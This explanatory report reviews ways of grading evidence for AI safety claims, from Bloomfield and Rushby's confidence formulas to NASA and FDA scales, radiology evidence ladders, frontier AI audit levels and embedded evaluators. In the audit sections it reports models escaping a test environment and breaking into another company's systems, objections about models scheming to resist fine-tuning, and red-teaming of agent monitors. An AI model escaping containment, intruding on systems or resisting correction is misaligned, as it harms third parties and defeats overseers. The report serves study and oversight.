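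Some subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which judgements affect which others, with software to calculate the probabilities. In their example, developers write both a program and the oracle that tests it from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can affect both. Using numbers that Bloomfield and Rushby admit are invented, the network gives a 33% chance that an incorrect program passes its tests. The chance falls to 13% if the developers first confirm that the specification is easy to test against.

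Probabilities can also show where more work would help. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in its argument. If the argument is right, the system errs on 0.05% of summaries, and if it is wrong, on 1%. The expected error rate is

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0975%

More than half of this comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Halving that chance would help exactly as much as halving the 0.05%.

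Precise numbers can also make people too confident. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

### The NASA review

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve earlier methods of calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Most used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed some details to see whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or usefully vary.

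Some methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. Under one such method, the overall safety claim of an argument covering 21 hazards scored 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the proof about one hazard was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still passed. When they instead added operating records showing that another hazard was happening far more often than allowed, the score was 0.777.

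The same method is sensitive to how analysts divide the hazards. Graydon and Holloway kept the worthless proof but merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or how it dealt with them. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but the second figure appears to be a mistake. The three remaining hazards have scores of 0.800, 0.050 and 0.815, and the method averages them, so the result should be 0.555. They seem to have divided the sum by 21 instead of 3. A fall to 0.555 is still large when only the grouping changed, but it doesn't clearly support their conclusion that the argument would now fail.

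Another method's result barely changes with confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When that confidence drops from 85% to 0.1%, the method's confidence that the system is safe drops only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

A fourth method assesses how often failures happen separately from how severe they are, so it can't distinguish between systems that pair the same frequencies and severities differently. Graydon and Holloway invented two such systems. The worst failure is among the rarest in one and the most common in the other, which makes the second system about a million times riskier.

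The hospital would make a similar mistake if it combined all its correctness ratings into one score and all its relevance ratings into another before combining the two. An irrelevant proof and a faulty test on real patients could together look fairly correct and fairly relevant, although neither piece of evidence is both correct and relevant.

### What the newer method fixes

Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method fixes the problem with the hazard list. It treats the list's completeness as a side-claim and multiplies confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in that side-claim. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90%, then 85% confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% confidence gives 0.09%.

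The formulas can still hide a weak subclaim. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 60%, their average is 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their formulas are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many, but reply that a very weak one would already have failed the logical review. This is a good answer if the reviewers know about the problem, but less reassuring for a subclaim that only just passes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using their older, more pessimistic formulas as an extra check. In this example the doubts add up to 135%, so the sum-of-doubts formula gives zero confidence, which should prompt a second look.

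Dividing a subclaim can change the average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the first is divided into ten subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because if someone divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole. A simpler solution is to divide the weight as well. If each of the ten parts gets 5% of the total weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

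Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that nobody had shown that these methods give trustworthy results when ordinary safety analysts use them. They suggested testing whether different people get similar figures and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. This problem remains because Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples rather than tests like these.

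### A safety case about cyberattacks

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's older formulas to part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument concerns new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The claim there is that the developer would detect such an attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and take the model offline within another day.

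The calculation for this seven-day limit has seven parts: the three stages, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that there are no delays between them. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three stages. After they included doubts about the side-claims, multiplying the confidence in all seven parts gave 20% confidence in the limit, while adding up the doubts left zero confidence. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same calculation, a safety case with 70 parts would require about 99.93% confidence in each.

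Bloomfield and Rushby later reanalysed this example with their newer method and got about 22%. Multiplying is still correct because each stage depends on the one before. They call the result exact, which it is for the claim that every stage meets its own deadline. But if detection takes two days and the update takes three, the developer can still take the model offline within seven days, so confidence in meeting that limit could be higher than 22%.

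The 60%, 90% and 80% were illustrative. To get better estimates, Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The copies played 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds, so the weights may reflect resistance to revision as much as knowledge.

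Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions posted on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the site's users.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to the safety case was valid. It gave 19% for the objection that a model might scheme to resist fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% for each of the other seven. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, but their accuracy can't be checked because these questions have no known answers. The panel gave 67% for the objection that companies have reasons not to shut a model down, and 69% for the very different objection that serious attacks may stay secret. The model may just have been rating most objections as "quite likely" without distinguishing between them.

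Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify. Some depend on what people will do, such as whether executives would follow an emergency plan that costs them money. Nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that no one has imagined. Thorough arguments also get lower totals, because every extra claim with any doubt reduces the total. Assessors can correct for this by hand, but the corrections are subjective. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only 1 had a positive view.

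They still think the exercise is worthwhile because trying to produce the numbers can improve a safety case. The numbers can also help developers decide which objections to investigate first, even if nobody should rely on the final figure.

### High ratings for an unproven claim

The hospital's pilot, E3, ranks first whether the committee uses the lowest of its three ratings or their average. All three ratings are high, but the claim is still unproven because the pilot's upper bound is 1.2%, twelve times the claimed limit of 0.1%.

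If the pharmacists had found 20 errors instead of 1, the claim would almost certainly be false, but the ratings would still be 3/4/4. They measure how well the evidence can inform the committee, not whether it supports the claim, so the hospital also needs to record what each result shows.

| Evidence | Ratings | What it shows about the error rate | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 4/2/1 | Zero for the 70% of allergies in the structured field, if the field is right and nothing else in the summary contradicts it | Any information about the other 30% |
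| E2 | 2/2/3 | At most 0.0998%, if the script catches every error and synthetic records are like real ones | An outside check and real patients |
| E3 | 3/4/4 | At most 1.2%, if all 400 patients had a drug allergy | Enough patients |

E2's low bound can't be combined with E3's high relevance, because the bound comes from synthetic records, and testing 400 real patients doesn't make those records more realistic. Adding the proof doesn't justify the claim either, because the pilot includes too few patients whose allergy appears only in free-text notes.

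The committee could use the ratings to decide which results to take seriously, for example by requiring at least a 3 on every scale, and then compare those results with the claim. Only E3 would meet that requirement, and its result would not support the claim. A new pilot with no errors in 3,000 allergy patients would also be rated 3/4/4, but the upper bound on its error rate would be just under 0.1%, low enough to support the claim.

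## Rating scales in engineering and medicine

Engineers and doctors have graded evidence for decades, so the hospital could borrow a scale instead of writing its own. It would first need to know what each scale measures, because a high grade might mean that someone examined a product thoroughly, that a simulation matches reality, or that a study measured patients' health.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, in use since 1999, are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A product that passes gets an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7.

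| Level | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification and a check of the user guidance, with no help from the developer |
| EAL2 | Design information and test results from the developer as well |
| EAL3 | A thorough investigation of the product and its development |
| EAL4 | More design documents, analysis and tests; usually the highest level that is affordable for an existing product |
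| EAL5 | Rigorous development with some specialist security engineering |
| EAL6 | Specialist security engineering throughout, to protect valuable assets |
| EAL7 | Extensive mathematical analysis, practical only for products with a narrow function |

A higher level means that the evaluation was more thorough, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. Each evaluation has its own Security Target, a document that lists the security features examined. Suppose the hospital's vendor gets EAL6 for a Security Target that covers only the login screen, and a rival gets EAL4 for one that also covers the encryption of patient records. The rival's product may well be safer. The level therefore measures something close to correctness, and the buyer has to read the Security Target to judge relevance.

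Vendors often add a plus sign, as in "EAL4+", when the evaluation included extra requirements. The sign doesn't show which requirements these were.

In the 1990s, vendors reported spending $1 million or even $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4. There is little or no published evidence that products with higher levels provide their security features more reliably. By contrast, researchers have tested whether higher grades on GRADE, the medical scale, indicate more reliable evidence.

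### NASA's scale for simulations

Engineers often can't test a spacecraft in real conditions before flying it, so they rely on simulations. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current edition of NASA-STD-7009, has eleven factors for grading simulations. Five concern how engineers built the simulation, and six concern how they used it to get a particular result. Three factors appear in both groups.

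| Factor | Stage | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Both | Informal records show where some of the data came from | All data are accurate enough and traceable to the real system |
| Verification | Building | Informal checks of some features | Reliable checks of the whole simulation, with all errors within requirements |
| Validation | Building | The concept suits the problem | All outputs match the real system over its full range of operation |
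| Use assessment | Use | The right type of simulation, but a new or very different use | Within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| Uncertainty | Use | A description in words of the sources of uncertainty | A statistical analysis that includes every known source |
| Robustness | Use | A guess from similar problems about which inputs matter | Measured effects of changing most inputs, including the key ones |
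| Technical review | Both | A favourable informal review by colleagues | A favourable independent review that also reproduces the results |
| Process management | Both | Informal procedures | Controlled procedures that improve through measurement and feedback |

Level 0 means insufficient evidence for any of the factors, and levels 2 and 3 fall in between. A simulation has to meet every condition for a level to receive it.

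The hospital could use the validation factor on E2, because the program that generated the vendor's 3,000 records is a kind of simulation. The program would get a 1 if its design merely made sense, roughly a 2 if its records matched those of a similar hospital in some important ways, a 3 if they matched this hospital's in all important ways, and a 4 if they matched in every way for every kind of patient. A 1 would be a good reason not to rely on E2, however many records the vendor had tested.

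The use assessment factor combines a simulation's suitability for a purpose and its history of similar uses into one score. Levels 2 to 4 all require similar earlier uses, so the first use of any simulation gets a 1 at best, even if engineers have validated it for that purpose. A reader who sees only the 1 can't tell whether the simulation is unsuitable or just new.

NASA advises against combining or comparing the factors because it considers them largely independent. They may be less independent than that, since a technical review can only get a 4 if it is favourable and covers all the other factors in its group. Poor validation would therefore probably lower the rating for review as well. Adding up the ratings would then count the same fault twice, which is another reason not to do it.

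The standard doesn't set a minimum level for any factor. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports where it fell short. How strictly a project should follow the standard depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation (from 1, negligible, to 5, controlling) and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be (from I, negligible, to V, catastrophic).

An allergy error can kill, so the hospital's decision would be in the worst category for consequences. If the vendor's synthetic test were the only evidence, its influence would be 5 and the full standard would apply. If the hospital also had ample results from its own wards, the test's influence could drop to 1, and managers could decide how much of the standard to follow.

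### V&V 40 and the risk of the decision

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a similar scale for simulations of medical devices. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, is still the current edition. It has 13 factors in three groups:

- Verification (five factors) asks whether the computer solves the equations correctly. The factors are software quality, correct code, errors from dividing space and time into small steps, errors in the solving method, and mistakes by users.
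- Validation (six factors) asks whether the results match an experiment. The factors are the form of the model, its inputs, the test samples, the test conditions, whether the simulation and experiment had equivalent inputs, and how well the outputs agree.
- Applicability (two factors) asks whether the outputs and the experiment are relevant to the intended use.

Verification is mostly about correctness. Validation and applicability are two parts of relevance. Validation is about how well the simulation matches an experiment, and applicability is about how relevant that experiment is to the intended use. A simulation might match a laboratory experiment perfectly and still predict poorly what happens in patients.

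The required levels depend on "model risk", which combines the simulation's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* (Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues, 2022) gives a full example. The team, which included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), simulated a pump that supports a failing heart. The simulation was meant to help engineers see whether a given pump speed lets the aortic valve open and moves enough blood to keep a patient alive.

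Santiago and colleagues rated the influence of the simulation as low, because the pump would still need animal tests and clinical trials. They rated the consequences as high, because a bad pump speed could lead to blood clots or death. Together, these ratings gave a risk of 3 out of 5, so they set medium goals for most factors. They then compared the simulation with a silicone heart in a water tank, using two heartbeat patterns and three pump speeds. The table shows seven of their 23 ratings, where A is always the lowest level.

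| Factor | Scale | Goal | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: comparing the code with known exact solutions | A–D | C | D |
| Verification: errors from dividing space and time into steps | A–C | B | C |
| Validation: number of test samples | A–C | A | A |
| Validation: range of test conditions | A–D | B | C |
| Validation: agreement with the experiment | A–C | B | B |
| Applicability: relevance of the outputs | A–C | B | C |
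| Applicability: overlap between the tests and the intended use | A–D | B | C |

The simulation met all 23 goals and exceeded 12 of them. The work took more than 100 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year).

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team set its own goals and graded its own work. Three of the goals were an A, which almost any simulation would meet. All three concerned test samples, and the team was using existing data from a single silicone heart. The intended use was also only to reproduce the laboratory experiment, so the applicability ratings don't show how well the simulation would predict blood flow in a patient. Readers need to see the goals and the intended use as well as the grades.

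The letters also mean different things for different factors. B is the higher of two levels for the number of test conditions, but the second of four for their range. For this reason, *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* had to adjust the target for each factor separately when it converted its V&V 40 ratings to a five-level scheme from the FDA.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

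V&V 40 covers simulations based on physics, but the FDA has adapted its treatment of risk for AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. For example, a company might use a model's predictions to reduce the number of animal studies. The guidance has seven steps:

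1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The first three steps draw on V&V 40. Higher-risk models should have stricter tests and more detailed documents. But the FDA did not carry over the 13 graded factors. Some of them would make little sense for a model that learned from data and solves no physical equations. Without levels, though, a company and a reviewer may disagree about what is adequate for a medium-risk model.

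The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA website labelled it "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and in June the agency's list of publications, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, included no later version. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm newsletter *FDA In Flux* (Mintz, 2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper that proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Nobody can test every possible input to such a device, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. The device would first be tested on benchmarks for knowledge, safety and communication,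 and would then have to be shown to work in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

### Commercial radiology AI on a six-level ladder

The clearest use of an evidence scale on AI products comes from radiology. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) adapts a scale that Fryback and Thornbury developed for medical imaging in 1991. The last column of the table below adds invented equivalents for the hospital's system.

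| Level | What the study examines | Equivalent for discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software works technically and might be clinically useful | Does the same record produce the same summary twice? |
| 2 | The accuracy of the software on its own | How many summaries have an allergy error? |
| 3 | Its effect on doctors' diagnoses | Do family doctors get a more accurate picture of their patients? |
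| 4 | Its effect on treatment decisions | Do they prescribe differently? |
| 5 | Its effect on patients' health | Do fewer patients have allergic reactions? |
| 6 | Its costs and benefits for society | Do the benefits justify the price? |

Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 AI products certified for sale in Europe. They found 237, which covered only 36 of the products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for the 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found 421 more papers. A paper can count at more than one level.

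| Level | First study (237 papers) | Papers added by the update (421) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 (23%) | 128 (30%) |
| 2 | 153 (65%) | 241 (57%) |
| 3–6 | 53 (22%) | 99 (24%) |

The figures for the first study come from the update. Van Leeuwen and colleagues originally reported 63 papers at level 1 and 64 at level 3 or above, but they had probably counted some papers twice, for instance once at level 3 and again at level 4. The count at level 2, where this couldn't happen, is 153 in both studies.

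Only the increase at level 1 was statistically significant. The share of papers about effects on doctors, patients or society hardly changed, but more products had at least one such paper. The next table sorts products by the highest level any of their papers reached.

| Highest level | All products, 2020 | All products, 2023 | Same 85 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
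| No peer-reviewed evidence | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| 1–2 | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| 3–6 | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

This is real progress, though the method exaggerates it somewhat. Old papers still count towards a product's rating, so its highest level can't fall, even if the vendor has replaced the version that was studied. The figures are also several years old. Antonissen and colleagues mention two major studies of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI and PRAIM, that came out too late to be included. A product with no published papers may still have evidence, because vendors must give clinical evidence to European certifiers but don't have to publish it.

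The ladder grades studies by the question they address, not by how well they answer it. A careless study of patients' health ranks above a careful study of accuracy, and one paper is enough to move a product to level 5. Antonissen and colleagues therefore recorded signs of quality separately. The share of papers with data from several hospitals or clinics rose from 30% to 41%. The share independent of the vendor fell from 49% to 45%, and the share that followed patients forward in time fell from 19% to 16%, but both falls could be due to chance.

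A higher level isn't always better for a particular claim either. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that level 2 may be enough for software that takes measurements in place of a radiologist, and that more ambitious studies could just make the software more expensive. The hospital's allergy claim is about an error rate, so it also needs evidence at level 2. A study showing that the system saves money would be at level 6 but wouldn't show how often the summaries get allergies wrong.

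Claims about patients' health need evidence from the top of the scale. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* reviewed 21 products for detecting broken bones. Most of the published evidence was at level 3, and some arguably reached level 4, but none of it showed a benefit to patients' health. A hospital that bought one of these products to help patients recover faster would have had no direct evidence that it would.

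### Understandability is missing

The four scales cover different parts of what the hospital wants to know.

| Scale | Correctness | Relevance | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Depth of the evaluation | The buyer must judge it from the Security Target | No grade |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Mainly verification and data pedigree | Mainly validation and use assessment | No grade, but rules for reports |
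| V&V 40 | Mainly verification | Validation and applicability | No grade |
| Radiology ladder | No grade | The kind of effect a study examines | No grade |

Aviation provides a good argument for grading correctness and relevance separately. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has been due to a failure to verify that a system meets its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor. If correctness and relevance had been averaged into one rating, a high score for verification could have hidden this problem.

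The FDA makes a similar distinction in other guidance, a March 2026 draft on alternatives to animal testing, including computer models. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the FDA treats a method's reliability and reproducibility separately from its relevance to human biology, and also considers whether the method is good enough for the particular decision.

None of the four scales has a grade for understandability. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance can fail by addressing the wrong risks, using inadequate techniques, or communicating its claims badly to the public and other stakeholders. The scales help with the first two problems but mostly leave the third to whoever writes the report. V&V 40 is explicitly for practitioners who already know its terminology. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, published by the FDA and its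 European counterpart in January 2026, includes "clear, essential information" among its ten principles but has no levels for grading it.

NASA does the most to inform readers. Its engineers must warn decision-makers if they broke an assumption or missed a target, and must include an uncertainty estimate or state clearly that they don't have one. If they used a simulation outside its validated range, they must attach a warning to the results that explains how far outside it was and what the consequences might be. NASA also recommends including the views of engineers who disagree. Under such rules, the vendor's report on E2 would need a prominent warning if nobody had compared the synthetic records with real ones.

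These rules cover what the report contains but don't require that anyone understand it. A committee member could read a report on E3 that follows them all and still wrongly conclude that the system errs once in 400 summaries. NASA could add a twelfth factor for understandability, scoring a report 4 if its readers can state the main result, its uncertainty and its most serious limitation without help.

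## Rating scales in AI audits, safety cases and regulation

Since 2024, researchers and regulators have written several rating schemes specifically for AI. Most grade an audit, a company's working practices, a type of argument or the completeness of a report, and few grade individual pieces of evidence. If the hospital's vendor advertises a good grade, the committee needs to know what the grade applies to.

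### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that make the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor has access to more information, spends longer on the audit and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What could still go unnoticed |
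|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | That the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor and that the sampled areas are typical | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs |
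| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, the training data, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Very little, since the company may be trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

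For a result like E2, an AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the vendor's word that it had reported every run of its test. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the vendor's tests, look for signs that the vendor had reported only its best results, and check that the tested model is the one on sale.

AAL-4 is meant to be "treaty-grade", meaning good enough for the US and China to verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

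Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likens AAL-1 to existing external evaluations. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of AAL-2 and above the most expansive anyone has proposed.

An AAL describes how confident the auditor can be, whatever the conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could show very convincingly that a company's safeguards are poor. The level also applies to the audit as a whole, not to each piece of evidence. An AAL-2 audit might base one finding on a test that the auditors reran and another on a single interview, and a reader who saw only the level couldn't tell which finding had better support.

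Checking more of what the company says mostly improves correctness. Covering more of the company improves relevance, because auditors can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditors examine the company's best-behaved product, while a riskier one runs elsewhere.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
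- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together.
- The public website is secure, but the files that contain the model are not.

A vendor's audit of its main product could be entirely correct but barely relevant to a hospital that bought a cheaper version with different settings.

An audit can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind a serious incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from wider access, but its argument seems right. An AAL-1 audit that examined only the released model would probably have missed the problem.

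### Whether more access makes a better audit

The levels assume that deeper access makes an audit more reliable. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Probes with the least access received only the model's final output, while those with more also received its raw scores and then data from one internal layer after another.

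More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. But deep access was decisive in detecting whether a developer was passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

The last task was to detect lies by four language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to further layers added little. For kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, extra access sometimes didn't help at all, but larger probes still helped.

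The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not apply to commercial systems. A skilled human auditor might also make better use of deep access than a probe can. But the study gives good reason not to treat access as a measure of quality. The hospital's claim is about an error rate, which resembles the first task, so the pharmacists would probably learn more from another 3,000 real summaries than from looking inside the model. Access would matter much more if they suspected the vendor of faking its results.

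### Audits since January 2026

Several companies have since let outside evaluators work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the first of this kind. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

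In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Neither assessment fits the AAL scale well. Both gave evaluators a view of a company's internal workings, which suggests AAL-2, but one lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, and the other lasted six days, which is shorter than is typical of any level. The investigators at OpenAI also lacked the ability to query the model, which even AAL-1 requires. A single level can't describe an audit that has deep access in one respect and almost none in another.

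Later arrangements give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like that of employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people and cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The arrangement therefore falls short of AAL-3, where auditors can examine anything.

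Anthropic is also developing its own three tiers for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. The tiers rank evaluators' access and freedom to publish, so a third-tier evaluator could still run a bad test.

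In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Checking individual claims would suit ratings for correctness and relevance much better than giving the whole audit a single level, because readers could see which evidence supports which claim.

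### The Carnegie Mellon framework

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents a method, designed by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, for outsiders to assess a single AI system and the work behind it. The assessors interview people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then fill in a "maturity matrix" whose 41 rows cover topics from the system's purpose to its monitoring after release.

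Each row gets two grades from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading), one for the process people followed and one for the outcome. For the outcome of monitoring, no monitoring gets a 1, partial monitoring gets a 2, and comprehensive monitoring with named staff gets a 3. A 4 also requires automatic alerts in regular use and regular interviews with users and affected people.

The rows belong to five stages of development, and fixed rules turn each stage's grades into one of four ratings.

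| Rating | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessors had too little access | They could not grade at least one row |
| 2 | The work falls short of baseline expectations | At least one grade is a 1 |
| 3 | The work meets baseline expectations but not best practice | The lowest grade is a 2 |
| 4 | The work meets best practice | Every grade is a 3 or 4 |

The overall rating is the lowest of the five stage ratings, so it is sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose a system deserves a 4, but assessors have a 2% chance of wrongly lowering each of the matrix's 82 grades to a 2. If their mistakes are independent, the system will be rated below 4 about 81% of the time. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the framework's report template, reduces this problem by listing every grade, so readers can see which one lowered the rating.

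A rating of 1 describes the audit, while the other three ratings describe the system. An excellent vendor that withholds one set of documents gets a 1, and a careless vendor that shares everything gets a 2. This may encourage openness, but a reader who sees only the numbers will probably conclude that the careless vendor has the better system.

The team tried the framework on two real systems. The first, a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, was already out of service. The team interviewed four employees and learned that the firm had built the tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The second, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, was still being tested. The team interviewed seven people about it, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people but had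 no way to find out.

These findings are useful, but the trials tested only part of the framework. The team did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, so the grades for outcomes remain largely untested. The team also used the first case to develop the matrix, so that case is weak evidence that the matrix works.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance saw a short presentation of the framework and were mostly positive. Three worried about errors, for example because assessors might judge the same facts differently. One found the framework too general, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The experts hadn't used the framework, and neither the trials nor the interviews tested whether two teams would give the same system the same grades.

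### Ratings of safety arguments

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, considers four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: the system is incapable of causing one, other controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The paper rates examples of these arguments by how practical they are, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would work for much more capable systems.

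Such ratings can help a developer decide which arguments to work on, but they can't show whether a particular argument succeeds. A developer who says a model can't help with a cyberattack might have had skilled testers work on it for months or might have tried ten simple prompts. The type of argument is the same in both cases, though the months of testing provide stronger evidence. The radiology ladder has a similar weakness.

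The AALs could help here, because they specify how much of a safety case the auditor checks. At AAL-2 the auditor verifies most or all of it, and at AAL-3 the auditor directly verifies every important part. Unlike the methods that multiply probabilities, the levels don't produce a figure for confidence in the top claim.

### STREAM and the reporting of tests

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives a report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. There are 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a test marked by people has different criteria from one marked by a model. The criteria cover six topics:

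- the threat that the test concerns
- the questions and how the testers marked them
- the model version and how the testers drew out its abilities
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison with human experts or another baseline
- the conclusions

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They also asked the companies to comment. At least two of the three researchers had helped write STREAM, so other raters might find its criteria harder to apply.

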